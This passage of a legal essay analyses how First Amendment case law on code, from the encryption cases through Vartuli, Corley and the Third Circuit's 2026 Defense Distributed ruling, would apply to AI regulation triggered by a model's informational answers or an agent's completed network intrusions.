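A court would then apply strict scrutiny, as it would have without the relabelling. The legislature might even be worse off, because it would have worked on a definition that the court would ignore instead of building the kind of record that saved the terrorism statute in Holder. A government with good evidence on weapons uplift therefore has reason to say openly that it is restricting dangerous instructions.

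*Humanitarian Law Project* left one argument undecided. The government had suggested in passing that speech coordinated with terrorists has no protection at all, like the words that form a criminal conspiracy. Roberts declined to consider this because the government had not developed it. The government could develop the argument in a later case, though it would have more success applying it to the words of an actual accomplice than to a model's general ability to answer.

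### A trigger on completed intrusions

Under the network trigger, duties begin only when an agent completes a break-in during testing. The testers do not grade the agent's explanations, and a model that can only describe an attack does not trigger the duties.

The agent's commands may not be speech at all. If a developer argues that they are, the government has a good answer to each of the two questions. Breaking into someone's network is a crime regardless of what the agent writes, and the commands are the means of committing it. A small complication is that testers attack networks whose owners have agreed, so the intrusion that triggers the duty is itself lawful. The government would have to argue that the test measures an ability to do what would be a crime without the owner's consent. That argument is reasonable, but it stretches a doctrine about speech tied to actual crimes.

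The government has a stronger argument on the question of content. The law applies when the agent gains access, whether its code contains a political manifesto or only symbols, and the legislature's purpose is unrelated to any message. This argument holds only if the trigger depends on the result. If the drafters extended it to models that "write attack code" or "explain intrusion methods", regulators would again have to examine what the model wrote.

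A trigger limited to completed intrusions would not cover a model that prepares an entire attack and leaves the user to press one key. A legislature that wants to cover that model has to accept more constitutional risk.

*Chiles* also suggests how a developer might challenge a trigger. Chiles conceded that Colorado's law was valid in many applications and attacked only its application to her. A developer could likewise accept the trigger for agents but challenge it for a version of the model with no tools, whose output, like Chiles's therapy, consists only of words. The simplest defense against that challenge is to attach the duties only to versions that can act. This works for a model a company runs on its own machines but not for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can reconnect the tools. The government would have to use that possibility to justify restricting the version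 without tools.

### Is the line workable?

Jackson called the majority's approach "unprincipled and unworkable". In her view, it makes protection depend on happenstance, since a state may forbid a harmful treatment when the therapist uses a device but must meet strict scrutiny when she uses words. She also complained that the majority never explained why speech incident to conduct gets less protection, which leaves judges with little to guide them in new cases. The federal government's counsel, who argued on Chiles's side, gave this criticism some support by telling the justices that the Court "hasn't drawn a particularly clear line" about when speech is close enough to conduct. Counsel also called the case easy because it involved no conduct at all.

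Others anticipated this problem. After the oral argument, The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Line Between Conduct and Speech, Between Treatment and Non-Treatment* (2025) noted that several justices had asked how to tell treatment from non-treatment, and called the doctrine complex. FIRE, a free speech group that wanted Chiles to win, said the case depended on when words become "functionally indistinguishable from conduct". Since the decision, ACSH's *The First Amendment's Clinical Boundary* has proposed asking whether a doctor's speech is expressive or has become operational, as when a general opinion about a drug becomes advice to a particular patient. That line would suit AI regulators, because chatbots routinely give advice to particular users. But it is hard to reconcile with the result in *Chiles*, where the protected speech was a counselor's advice to particular clients.

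The best reply to Jackson is that judges can decide these cases without a general theory of conduct, by identifying what the person did that made the law apply and why the legislature cared about it. In *Cohen*, *Humanitarian Law Project* and *Chiles*, the law applied because of the person's words, and the legislature cared about what those words conveyed. Jackson's alternative is also easier to abuse, because every government can describe a respectable objective. Gorsuch pointed out that leading psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, so a law of that era forbidding counselors to affirm gay clients would probably have been accepted as a rule against substandard care. Jackson would guard against such pretexts by checking a law against medical consensus and a long record of similar laws. Her test would work worst for new technologies such as AI, whose regulation has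 neither to check against.

The reply is convincing for the two triggers above, one of which depends on an answer and the other on a break-in, but it leaves open how close a "close causal connection" between speech and a crime must be. Suppose a model dictates commands one at a time to a user who types them into a hospital's network without understanding any of them. Like Chiles, the model only produces words, and a person must act on them before they cause harm, but here that person contributes typing and no judgment. A developer could cite *Chiles* to argue that the dictation is speech, and a prosecutor could cite the same opinion to argue that it is part of the intrusion.

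## Trading software and DVD decryption: Vartuli and Corley

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered currency-trading software whose seller told customers to buy and sell on its signals without thinking. Those customers resemble the user who types a model's commands into a hospital's network without understanding them. The court held that the signals were not the kind of speech the First Amendment covers. A year later, in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), the same court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocks DVDs, even though it agreed that the program was speech. A government defending a functional trigger would probably rely on both cases.

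### Source code and the encryption cases

Programmers write software in source code, which is text in a language such as C or Java that a trained person can read. A computer cannot run that text directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine runs. Experienced programmers can read some object code, but most people cannot.

The first important disputes about code as speech concerned encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. In the 1990s, federal rules required a license to export encryption source code to almost every country (Fromer, 2001, *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech*). Posting code on the internet usually counted as exporting it, but printing the same code in a book did not.

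Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics professor, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. According to the Internet Library of Law and Court Decisions, the Ninth Circuit ruled for him two to one in May 1999, finding the licensing rule an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority reasoned that source code is meant for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to state their ideas precisely so that colleagues can check them. It gave no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge saw encryption source code as a tool for building a machine, even if professors also showed it to one another. The decision never became binding law, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case and then dismissed the appeal without a new ruling.

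Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for teaching. The government had already let him print such programs in his textbook. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score that most people cannot read. The court did not decide whether the export rules Junger challenged were constitutional. It sent the case back for the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which the rules might have survived. The code's function, as opposed to what it conveyed, would count at that stage.

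Both professors wanted to show code to people who would read it, but the customers in *Vartuli* never looked at the code. Those who followed the seller's instructions hardly thought about the program's output either.

### A trading system with nothing to interpret

Anthony Vartuli's company, AVCO, sold a system called Recurrence for trading currency futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a currency later at a price agreed now. The first two versions were books and the next three were computer programs. A customer fed live market prices into the program and, when it flashed "buy" or "sell," phoned the order to a broker. AVCO's advertisements told customers to "follow the signals with no second-guessing" and said they needed a "lack of ego". The advertisements also described $2,500 growing to well over $130,000, without disclosing that the trades were hypothetical. Customers who traded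 on the system lost substantial sums.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal agency that regulates these markets, sued AVCO and Vartuli for fraud and for failing to register as a commodity trading advisor. The fraud claims were fairly easy under the First Amendment, because the government may punish false advertising. The registration claim was harder because, as Judge Robert Sack wrote, a duty to register before engaging in protected speech is a typical prior restraint. He added that Recurrence's signals were not advertising, which the government may regulate more freely, and that it made no difference that its words appeared on a screen. The registration claim therefore depended on whether the signals were covered speech.

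Sack held that the signals were not protected speech, given the way AVCO sold them. The signals were words, but AVCO wanted customers to respond as a machine responds to a start button, "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". He listed the usual reasons for protecting speech, including the pursuit of truth, personal autonomy and democracy, and found that none of them applied. AVCO had unintentionally supported this view at trial, when it attacked the evidence of customers' losses by arguing that those customers had not followed the system. Sack saw no material difference between Recurrence and a program that placed the trades electronically, with a semiconductor instead of a person passing the signal along.

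Because the signals did not count as speech, the registration rule avoided the heavy presumption against prior restraints, and AVCO had only the protection that any business has against overreaching regulators. A government that wanted to license AI agents would hope for the same result.

Sack also limited the ruling. Some customers had doubtless treated the signals as advice to consider, and he accepted that the same words may well have been protected speech for them. AVCO still had to register for its automatic system, but the trial judge's order would have made it register even to sell Recurrence as academic commentary. Sack found that too broad and sent the order back for narrowing. By analogy, a developer that sold both an agent and a chatbot could not escape a duty to register the agent by arguing that the chatbot's answers are speech, and the government could not use the agent to justify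 registering the chatbot.

Sack noted that orders and instructions are common, and he did not mean that a doctor's instructions to a patient or a religious leader's commands to followers lose constitutional protection. Each kind needs its own careful analysis. His reasoning also had only two votes, since the third judge agreed with the result but thought the panel should have avoided the constitutional questions. Vartuli never argued that the registration rule was overbroad, meaning that it applied to too much protected speech by other people, but AI developers would almost certainly make an overbreadth argument.

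The user at the hospital looks much like AVCO's ideal customer, so *Vartuli* gives a prosecutor a good answer to the claim that dictated commands are protected advice. The answer is weaker against a developer that never told anyone to obey its model, because AVCO's marketing was essential to the ruling and chatbot companies commonly warn users to check the answers. A capability trigger also depends on what a model can do in a test, while Sack looked at how the seller presented the product and expected people to use it. A regulator who plans to rely on *Vartuli* should therefore collect evidence of how customers use an agent, in addition to test results.

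### A program that unlocks DVDs

Film studios encrypt DVDs so that only licensed players can play them. In 1999, Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. He was apparently trying to make DVDs play on Linux, an operating system with no licensed player at the time. Their program, DeCSS, removed the encryption and left a file that anyone could copy. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, wrote about DeCSS on his website and attached its source code and object code. He testified that leaving the code out would have been like running a story about a picture without printing the picture.

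The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids offering the public technology primarily designed to get around such digital locks. Eight studios sued, and the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered Corley to stop posting DeCSS and knowingly linking to copies elsewhere. Corley appealed, arguing that code is speech and that the law singled out his code because of its subject.

Judge Jon Newman agreed that code can be speech. A novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, he wrote, and a recipe is speech although it calls for an oven. He then considered three audiences for a programmer's code:

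- The computer receives instructions and carries them out. The First Amendment never protects this communication.
- The user runs the program and sees what it displays. The First Amendment may or may not protect this communication, and in *Vartuli* it did not.
- A fellow programmer reads the code and learns how it works. *Vartuli* had not involved this audience, and it was the reason DeCSS counted as speech.

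One file can serve all three audiences, so calling it speech did not settle how much protection Corley had. His lawyers compared code to blueprints and recipes. Newman replied that a blueprint or recipe has no practical result until a person understands it, decides to use it and acts on it, while code may need only a click. Some of Corley's supporters had argued that code is passive until somebody runs it. Newman accepted that somebody must run it but held that this "momentary intercession of human action" does not turn code into pure speech.

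The supporters had a serious point, because a stranger would have to decide to copy a film before Corley's posting could lead to any harm. Newman relied on Kaplan's answer. Kaplan had written that, because so many people want to bypass security measures, the only rational assumption is that someone will use any program that can. Every recipient could also pass on perfect copies of both the films and DeCSS. Kaplan concluded that the link between publication and misuse was close enough for the program's function to determine the level of scrutiny.

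Newman then held that the law was content-neutral. It applied to DeCSS "solely because of its capacity to instruct a computer to decrypt". He wrote that this "functional capability is not speech". He compared the law to a ban on selling skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be content-neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

The law therefore needed to pass only intermediate scrutiny, and it did. Newman acknowledged that the government could instead punish the people who gained unauthorized access, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive method. The evidence that DeCSS had increased piracy was indirect and included a sharp rise in advertisements for pirated DVDs after the program's release. Kaplan had found the threat real enough, and the Second Circuit affirmed his order. The government would probably have had to prove more under strict scrutiny.

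Links raised a harder question because a linked page may contain lawful material too. Kaplan had allowed liability only if there was clear and convincing evidence that a person knew the illegal program was on the page and linked to it to spread the program. Newman upheld the order without deciding whether the Constitution requires such a demanding standard.

Newman said in *Corley* that the government's purpose was the controlling consideration in deciding whether a law is content-neutral. The Supreme Court has since held, in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about a church's roadside signs, that a law that is content-based on its face must meet strict scrutiny even if the government's motive is innocent. The result in *Corley* probably still holds because the copyright statute describes technology by what it does. A trigger defined by a completed break-in would have the same advantage.

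*Corley* is most useful to a government that wants to stop a developer from publishing the weights of a model that can break into networks. Researchers who want to study the weights could compare themselves to the programmers who read DeCSS. The government would reply that it objects only to the model's ability to break in, which does not depend on anyone learning from the weights, and could ask for intermediate scrutiny. It could not make that argument about a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, because the danger there comes from the information.

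### The same order in a textbook, on a screen and in a broker's system

A textbook might illustrate a trading rule with an instruction to buy Swiss franc futures when the price crosses a certain level. The instruction is ordinary speech there, because readers have to understand it, judge it and place a trade themselves, and most will never place one. In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for publishers of trading books, newsletters, manuals and software who had challenged the same registration requirement that AVCO later failed to defeat. According to FindLaw's summary, the court reasoned that the agency was trying to regulate speech rather than trading, so the requirement was a prior restraint as applied to general advice. In March 2000, the agency exempted newsletter publishers, software developers and website operators from the requirement.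 *CFTC Surrenders on Licensing Speech* (Bullock, 2000) credited the change to the lawsuit, which Bullock's organization had brought.

Suppose that a program sends the order to a customer who always obeys. The customer reads the word "buy," understands it and phones the broker, but no longer decides whether to trade. At this point human intercession ends, and under *Vartuli* the order also stops being covered speech. If the customer began to think about the signals and ignore some of them, the same words might become covered speech again.

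When an agent sends orders straight to the broker's system, no customer reads, decides on or relays the individual trade. Under Sack's reasoning, this change has no constitutional significance, because the obedient customer was already only passing orders along. But it makes the government's case easier to prove. The Commission needed AVCO's advertisements to show that customers were not supposed to think, whereas with an agent it could use the agent's own records to show that no customer was involved in the trade.

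The customer will have made some decisions earlier, such as opening an account and turning the agent on. *Corley* suggests that these do not turn each later order into speech, since the person who ran DeCSS had also chosen to run it. AVCO's customer understood the signal but did not decide whether to follow it, while the DeCSS user decided to unlock a film but did not have to understand the code. A person following a recipe has to understand the instructions and decide to follow them, which is why a weapons recipe belongs with informational capabilities even when the reader is determined to use it.

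Many AI agents ask for approval before an important step, and a developer might argue that the approval button restores human intercession. It could if the agent explained the trade and the customer sometimes refused. A customer who approves every request unread does no more than AVCO's customers did when they phoned their brokers. A court would have to look at how people use the button.

### Kerr and Tien on overprotecting code

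Newman's rule that code is speech whenever a programmer could learn from it is very broad. The law professor Orin Kerr had attacked similar reasoning in Junger's case in a 2000 article on whether courts were overprotecting code. He argued that code always conveys information about itself, so a test based on conveying information would extend the First Amendment to all code. Handing someone a padlock is also a good way to show how it works, but a padlock is not speech. Kerr observed that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach bank robbery. The Third Circuit quoted that passage in 2026 when it rejected blanket coverage for code and disagreed with the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to music.

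Newman answered Kerr in a footnote. He argued that code, unlike a padlock, is communication because it is written in a notation that people can understand. If most programs are therefore speech, he wrote, that is because they carry so much information, and it is no reason to deny them coverage. This answers the padlock example but not Kerr's main worry, because software that nobody ever reads would still be covered. Newman could adopt such a broad rule because he then applied a mild test.

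Lee Tien, one of Corley's lawyers, defended coverage on a different basis. Post (2000), in *Encryption Source Code and the First Amendment*, describes Tien's view that the First Amendment presumptively covers every speech act, in which a speaker uses the conventional meaning of words or symbols to make a hearer understand something. Tien argues that we should ask what a person is doing with software, not whether it is speech or a machine. A programmer who publishes source code for others to read may be performing a speech act.

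Post thinks Tien is right about the method but wrong about speech acts. Contracts and product warnings are speech acts, yet governments regulate both without First Amendment review. Using a film projector is not a speech act, but a law requiring a license to use one would raise First Amendment questions because it would affect which movies people could see. Post would therefore ask whether the regulated activity is part of a medium through which people exchange ideas. An article discussing encryption code is part of such a medium, in print or online, but a disk that a consumer buys to encrypt messages, without knowing what the code contains, seems on its face no different from computer hardware.

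Post's approach is the most useful of these for AI, although he admits that the line between discussing code and using it is messy. Under it, a researcher's paper about an agent could be speech while the agent's break-in is not. His projector example shows why a license for a whole general-purpose model could still raise a First Amendment question, even if the trigger is functional.

Kerr and Tien disagree less about agents than about published code. Kerr's bank robbery example applies almost exactly to an agent's intrusion, because a break-in is no less a break-in when an observer can learn a great deal from it. Tien's definition requires a speaker who wants a hearer to understand something, and an agent's commands to a hospital server have no human hearer. Kerr and Tien would probably still disagree about a developer who posts an agent's source code for other programmers to study.

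### Where the comparison with agents weakens

Recurrence and DeCSS were fixed programs. Recurrence, the trading system Vartuli developed with a partner, applied the same rules even as its signals changed with the market. DeCSS only decrypted DVDs. A judge could learn from expert witnesses exactly what each program would do and who had written it.

An agent chooses its steps as it works. It may write a new script when it hits an unexpected password prompt, and take a different route on a second attempt. No programmer wrote the commands or knew in advance what they would be, which weakens the developer's claim to be speaking through them. Unlike the program Bernstein wrote to express his ideas, an agent's improvised script expresses no idea that its developer had. People may read the log later, and publishing it could be speech, but their reading it does not make the intrusion communication.

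Authorship has become less clear even in ordinary software. In *Expressive Software Development*, Silva (2026) argues that courts should stop treating programming as writing, because developers now assemble applications largely from other people's components, often in a form they cannot read. He sees this work as largely editorial. That view could help a developer defend its choice of an agent's tools and settings, much as platforms defend their selection of posts. It would not help much with the agent's commands, because nobody selected them.

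An AI model's lack of a fixed function also creates a problem for the government. Congress limited the law in *Corley* to technology that is designed for breaking digital locks, has little other commercial use or is marketed for that purpose. DeCSS fitted that description, so banning it deprived the public of little except the chance to study its code. A general-purpose model that can break into networks would usually fall outside a similar definition, because most of its uses are lawful. If a legislature dropped those limits to cover the model, the government would find it harder to show that the law did not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

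Newman noted in a footnote that programs, apparently still rudimentary in 2001, could turn an English description into source code, and he predicted that computers would increasingly be able to carry out instructions written for people. He meant this as a reason to treat code as speech, but because agents can now act on English instructions, the government could also use it to argue for treating English as code. A user can paste a model's written method for entering a hospital's network into a separate agent and tell it to proceed, and the method then takes effect without anyone having understood it. A legislature could say that the written method itself has a functional capability. The better response is that the agent supplies the capability, so a trigger on the agent would deal with the danger and leave people free to read the method.

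## Printable gun files: Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey

In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime for anyone without a manufacturer's license to make a gun on a 3D printer, which builds objects from digital files. The same law made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state the files for printing a gun. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, dismissed a free speech challenge to the ban on sharing these files.

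The court ruled that the challengers had not explained what was expressive about these files. It did not decide whether the First Amendment covers the files, let alone whether it protects them. But it set out five factors for deciding when computer code is covered, and judges could apply the same factors to AI.

### The files and the statute

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for guns and gun parts. The best known is for the Liberator, an untraceable single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop supplying the files to the state's residents, saying that publishing them broke state nuisance and negligence law. The company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives until the legislature passed the new law that November. It now publishes online again but screens out unlicensed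 people in New Jersey. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group whose members want to receive the files and publish their own, joined the company's lawsuit.

The statute covers computer-aided design files, and other code or instructions in the form of a digital model, that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Distributing them includes displaying or sharing them, even for free.

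The company's complaint described several kinds of file. Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files are ready to print. Computer-aided design (CAD) files let a user build and alter a model of an object, but they need more preparation before printing. The complaint also described plain text files about assembling guns and about federal gun laws. Judge Cheryl Krause, who wrote the Third Circuit's opinion, pointed out that the statute does not restrict files about gun laws. A written assembly guide would probably fall outside it too, because it is not a digital model.

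The legislature thus drew a line much like the one between informational and functional capabilities. People in New Jersey may explain how a printed gun works but may not give an unlicensed person a file that a printer can use to make one. The file is a hard case for that line because someone who prints a Liberator has to decide to make a gun but does not have to understand the geometry in the file. Someone who ran DeCSS likewise did not have to understand decryption.

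### Is "may be used" too vague?

The challengers also argued that the words "may be used" were too vague for a criminal law, because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause read the law to make guilt depend on whether the file is able to program a printer to make a gun, whatever else it can do, and not on any particular programmer's skill. That is a question of fact, and juries routinely decide technical questions of fact.

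This part of the ruling is useful to people drafting capability triggers, which also rely on words like "can" and "able to". It is less useful for a broad trigger, because Krause relied partly on the statute's narrow range of file types, which leaves out the vast majority of files. A law covering any model that "may be used" to make a weapon would have no such limit, since almost any capable model could help with some part of the work. A trigger defined by a specific task and test would be much closer to New Jersey's law.

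### Why the challengers lost

A federal complaint must state facts that, if true, would entitle the plaintiff to win. The trial judge found that the complaint contained too few facts about the files, told the challengers what information he needed and gave them a chance to add it. They instead appealed without changing the complaint.

Krause found two fatal faults in the complaint. First, it did not show which files the statute restricted. It listed formats without saying which were CAD or CAM files, and as far as she could tell, a "file concerning" the Liberator might be a history of the pistol. Second, it did not show that any restricted file was expressive. The challengers had alleged that every file expressed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter", which Krause treated as a conclusion unsupported by facts. She upheld the dismissal without considering whether the law was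 content-based, a prior restraint or overbroad.

The two sides described the result differently. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, published by lawyers for a gun control group that had supported New Jersey in the case, argues that the court's reasoning applies fully to code for printing guns. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) blames the loss largely on legal technicalities. The Foundation's account is closer to what the court decided, and Everytown's title goes well beyond it. Still, the technical holding now binds every federal trial judge in the circuit. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) identifies a benefit for technology companies, because the court confirmed that the First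 Amendment can cover code if judges find it expressive enough.

### The five factors

Krause reasoned that code always does something, so a court cannot assume that it is also speech. Anyone who invokes the First Amendment must show that the law burdens a particular use of code that communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose, use or intent. Otherwise, she argued, a law against distributing ransomware would be suspect because it limits what programmers can express.

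She told judges to consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it in context, who is communicating with whom, the purpose for which the code operates, and what it communicates, if anything. She did not rank these factors or say how many a challenger needs. Applied to the two running examples, they come out roughly like this:

| Factor | A model's written answer about a nerve agent | An agent's command to a hospital's server |
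|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Ordinary prose, perhaps with formulas | A command or script that a programmer could often read |
| Use in context | A person reads it and decides what to do | The server carries it out, usually before anyone reads it |
| Who communicates with whom | A model, and arguably its developer, with a human user | One machine with another |
| Purpose | To inform the user | To get into the network |
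| What it communicates | Facts and methods | Nothing to a person, unless someone later reads the log |

Every factor except perhaps its technical nature weighs against treating the agent's command as protected speech. Agents often write scripts in ordinary programming languages, and courts in the encryption cases were most willing to protect human-readable source code. But Bernstein wrote his program for other cryptographers, whereas people read an agent's script only incidentally. Krause said that conduct does not become speech merely because it can communicate something.

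The written answer does well under the five factors except on who is communicating. Krause's examples were a programmer communicating with a person and a person communicating with a machine. No programmer composed the chatbot's answer, a problem that troubled Judge Conway in *Garcia* and that a government would emphasize. A developer could reply that the factors do not apply, since Krause required proof of expression only because code is "inherently functional" and an answer in English is not code. That reply seems right for an answer that a person reads.

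A developer that publishes a model's weights is more like Defense Distributed. Both distribute files that do nothing until someone loads them into a machine. People use the weights by running them, and hardly anyone reads them as text. It would be hard to name an idea that the numbers themselves convey. The developer's best argument is that the weights carry the model's answers to users, much as the unreadable data on a DVD carries a film.

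The developer would also find it easier to write an adequate complaint, because it could attach conversations and describe who reads them. Defense Distributed left out that kind of detail. If a version of the model were built only to break into networks, the same evidence would help the government, because the logs would contain instructions sent from one machine to another.

### How the court read Sorrell

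Defense Distributed argued that its code was protected because it was information, relying on the statement in *Sorrell* that creating and disseminating information is speech. Krause called that statement dictum. As she read the case, the Supreme Court assumed that the pharmacy data was a mere commodity and struck down Vermont's law because it discriminated by viewpoint and was meant to suppress marketing that conflicted with the state's goals.

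The company also cited *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the Supreme Court protected the disclosure of an illegally recorded phone call between union leaders about a teachers' contract. Krause noted that the justices had compared delivering the recording to delivering a pamphlet, because the purpose of the delivery was to let the recipient know what the callers had said. The conversation was also about a public issue. She concluded that neither case makes all information speech regardless of why people share it.

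Her summary leaves out Justice Kennedy's objection to singling out certain content and speakers. Calling his sentence dictum also does not dispose of the earlier cases he was summarizing, including *Bartnicki*.

Krause's reading gives the government limited help in defending an informational trigger. A developer in the Third Circuit cannot establish First Amendment coverage merely by calling a model's output information. It would have to show that the output informs people, which is not difficult for a chatbot. If *Sorrell* was mainly about viewpoint, it is also less useful against a viewpoint-neutral nerve agent rule. But Krause wrote almost seven weeks before *Chiles* kept strict scrutiny as the general rule, so her reading gives a government little reason to expect a milder test once a court finds that the model's answers are speech.

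*Sorrell* could still help Defense Distributed if a court reached the merits. According to Defense Distributed's request for Supreme Court review, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general singled out the company's director, Cody Wilson, and his supporters when the governor signed the law. The attorney general promised stronger tools to stop them and warned that "we will come after you". The company could argue that the state targeted a particular speaker. New Jersey could answer that it objected to Wilson's files, not his opinions, and that the statute applies to anyone who shares such files.

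### Is a synthesis route a chart or a book?

Krause thought the dispute resembled cases about navigational charts more than cases about pure speech. She relied on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a Ninth Circuit decision about a mushroom guide. People who trusted the guide while picking wild mushrooms became seriously ill and sued its publisher as if the book were a defective product. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher, calling the book "pure thought and expression" and contrasting it with aeronautical charts, which it described as technical tools like a compass.

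Krause also quoted a 1995 article by Robert Post, who later wrote about encryption code. According to Post, the First Amendment does not protect charts because we see them as inviting users to rely on them rather than as part of a dialogue.

A synthesis route is the series of reactions a chemist uses to make a compound, usually with quantities and temperatures. It partly resembles an aeronautical chart, in that it consists of technical data and a novice who gets one from a chatbot may be unable to check it and have to rely on it, as a pilot relies on a chart. If such reliance were enough to remove First Amendment coverage, most dangerous instructions would lose it when given to novices, the readers who worry regulators most.

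Dependence cannot be enough, though, because the mushroom pickers trusted the guide with their lives and the Ninth Circuit still treated it as a book. A better distinction is how much of the work the reader does. A pilot reads positions off a chart as if from an instrument, while someone with a mushroom guide has to judge whether a description matches the mushroom in front of them. A synthesis route is more like the book, because the person following it has to find ingredients, adapt the steps to the equipment at hand and notice when a reaction is going wrong. The comparison weakens if a model watches through a camera and tells a novice what to do at each moment, because the novice then contributes less judgment.

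The chart comparison has another weakness, which also applies to gun files. *Winter* was about liability for incorrect information, whereas a state that restricts a nerve agent synthesis route is worried that the information is correct. Holding a mapmaker liable for omitting a mountain is very different from letting a state ban accurate maps. Krause used the chart cases to show that some material that conveys information is not covered speech, and they offer some support for that. They offer much less support for a ban on accurate written instructions.

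### The petitioners' reply

On August 10, 2026, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They mainly object to the order of Krause's reasoning. They argue that a court should first ask whether code communicates anything to people and, if it does, treat it as covered by the First Amendment. The court would consider what the code can do only later, when deciding whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it.

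The petitioners compare code to threats and incitement. Both can have serious practical effects, yet the Supreme Court treats them as speech and asks when the government may punish them. The petitioners add that the Court extended the First Amendment to films, the internet and video games without excluding a whole medium because it was new. They also object that Krause's factors could force a plaintiff to include something like expert testimony in a complaint, before either side has gathered evidence.

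That last objection is weak here because the trial judge had told the plaintiffs what was missing and they chose not to supply it. The argument about order is better, because the government hardly has to justify even a careless law once a court uses function to deny coverage. A well-drafted law can usually still survive if the court considers function at the scrutiny stage instead, as the ban on posting DeCSS did in *Corley*.

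The petitioners also stress that their files do not run by themselves. Someone who wants a gun needs more software, a printer, materials and, as the complaint put it, human "volition and judgment". Judge Newman rejected a similar argument about DeCSS, but the argument is stronger here because printing a gun takes much more than a click. But most of that judgment concerns whether to make a gun and how to run the printer. The file determines the shape of each part, and the printer follows the file whether or not the owner understands it.

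The same argument works much better for a model's written answer about a nerve agent, but it does not work for an AI system that breaks into a network on its own.

An AI agent's developer might gain little if the petitioners won, because they do not ask the Court to protect every instruction to a machine. They accept *Vartuli*'s reasoning about software that bypasses the user's mind, and Defense Distributed writes that the relevant line is "communication to human beings, not functional capacity as such". On that view, the First Amendment still does not cover a command that only a server reads. A developer could have a stronger argument under *Junger*, which, read literally, protects all source code, including a script that no person was meant to see. But *Junger* calls for intermediate scrutiny, and a rule limited to completed break-ins would have a good chance of passing it.

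The outcome matters more to someone who publishes an agent's source code or a model's weights. Under Krause's approach, that person must prove that the files communicate something before the government has to defend its rule. Under the petitioners' approach, the First Amendment would from the start cover published source code that programmers can learn from. Coverage of weights would remain uncertain, because the petitioners' rule is about code that communicates.

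### The claimed split with Junger

The petitioners say that federal appeals courts openly and admittedly disagree, which is a common reason for the Supreme Court to take a case. The Sixth Circuit in *Junger* treated source code as speech and left its function for later, and Krause expressly refused to follow that approach. The petitioners also cite *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit described other circuits as agreeing that writing and sharing code is protected speech. *Green* adds little because the government had conceded First Amendment coverage.

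The Third and Sixth Circuits do conflict, but more narrowly than the petitioners suggest. Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to a musical score because writing a score, unlike writing code, cannot by itself make anything happen. A programmer with no evidence that anyone would read his source code could establish First Amendment coverage in Ohio and fail to in New Jersey. Professor Junger would probably have satisfied Krause, because he wanted to use his code to teach. *Corley* supports both sides, since Newman held that a programmer's communication with a computer is never protected.

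The petitioners' question is also worded too favorably to them. They ask whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code", which assumes that the code is communicative, something Krause said they had not shown. Winning on that question might not revive their lawsuit, because Krause separately faulted them for failing to say which files New Jersey's statute restricts. That problem would remain even if every file were speech.

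One other court has used the factors. In *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, a Florida company and the operator of its website sued two California officials over the state's restrictions on distributing code for printed guns. AmmoLand's *CTRL+PEW Sues California in Federal Court Over 3D-Printed Gun Files* (2026) reports that they accuse California of trying to control speech that they create and host entirely in Florida. According to Defense Distributed, the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida called the Third Circuit's approach "persuasive" on February 27, 2026, and adopted the five factors, but refused temporary relief because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts for it to apply them.

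The same district court decided *Garcia*, where Judge Conway also expected the party claiming speech to explain why its material was speech. Neither ruling was final on the point, and neither binds other courts, but they suggest that an AI company should not expect a judge to accept without evidence that its material is speech.

The Florida plaintiffs have since rewritten their complaint, which Defense Distributed would not do. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) adds new plaintiffs and describes files in STEP and STL, two common formats for 3D models, as expressive works. That description alone would not have satisfied Krause, who wanted facts about how people use the files and what they learn from them. If the new complaint includes those facts, the case could produce the ruling on gun files that the Third Circuit never gave.

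### Where the Supreme Court petition stands

The U.S. Supreme Court docket for No. 26-184, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition. The Court requested a response on September 24, which means that at least one justice wanted to hear from the state, but the Court makes such requests in many cases that it later declines. New Jersey filed its brief opposing review on November 25, 2026. The docket showed no later entry as of December 2, so the justices had not yet announced whether they would hear the case.

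The justices could also take the case without addressing code, because the petition's other question is where the lawsuit belongs. A Texas judge sent it to New Jersey in 2021, the Fifth Circuit held that he should not have, and the New Jersey court refused to send it back. That dispute between two circuits is unusual enough to interest the justices by itself.

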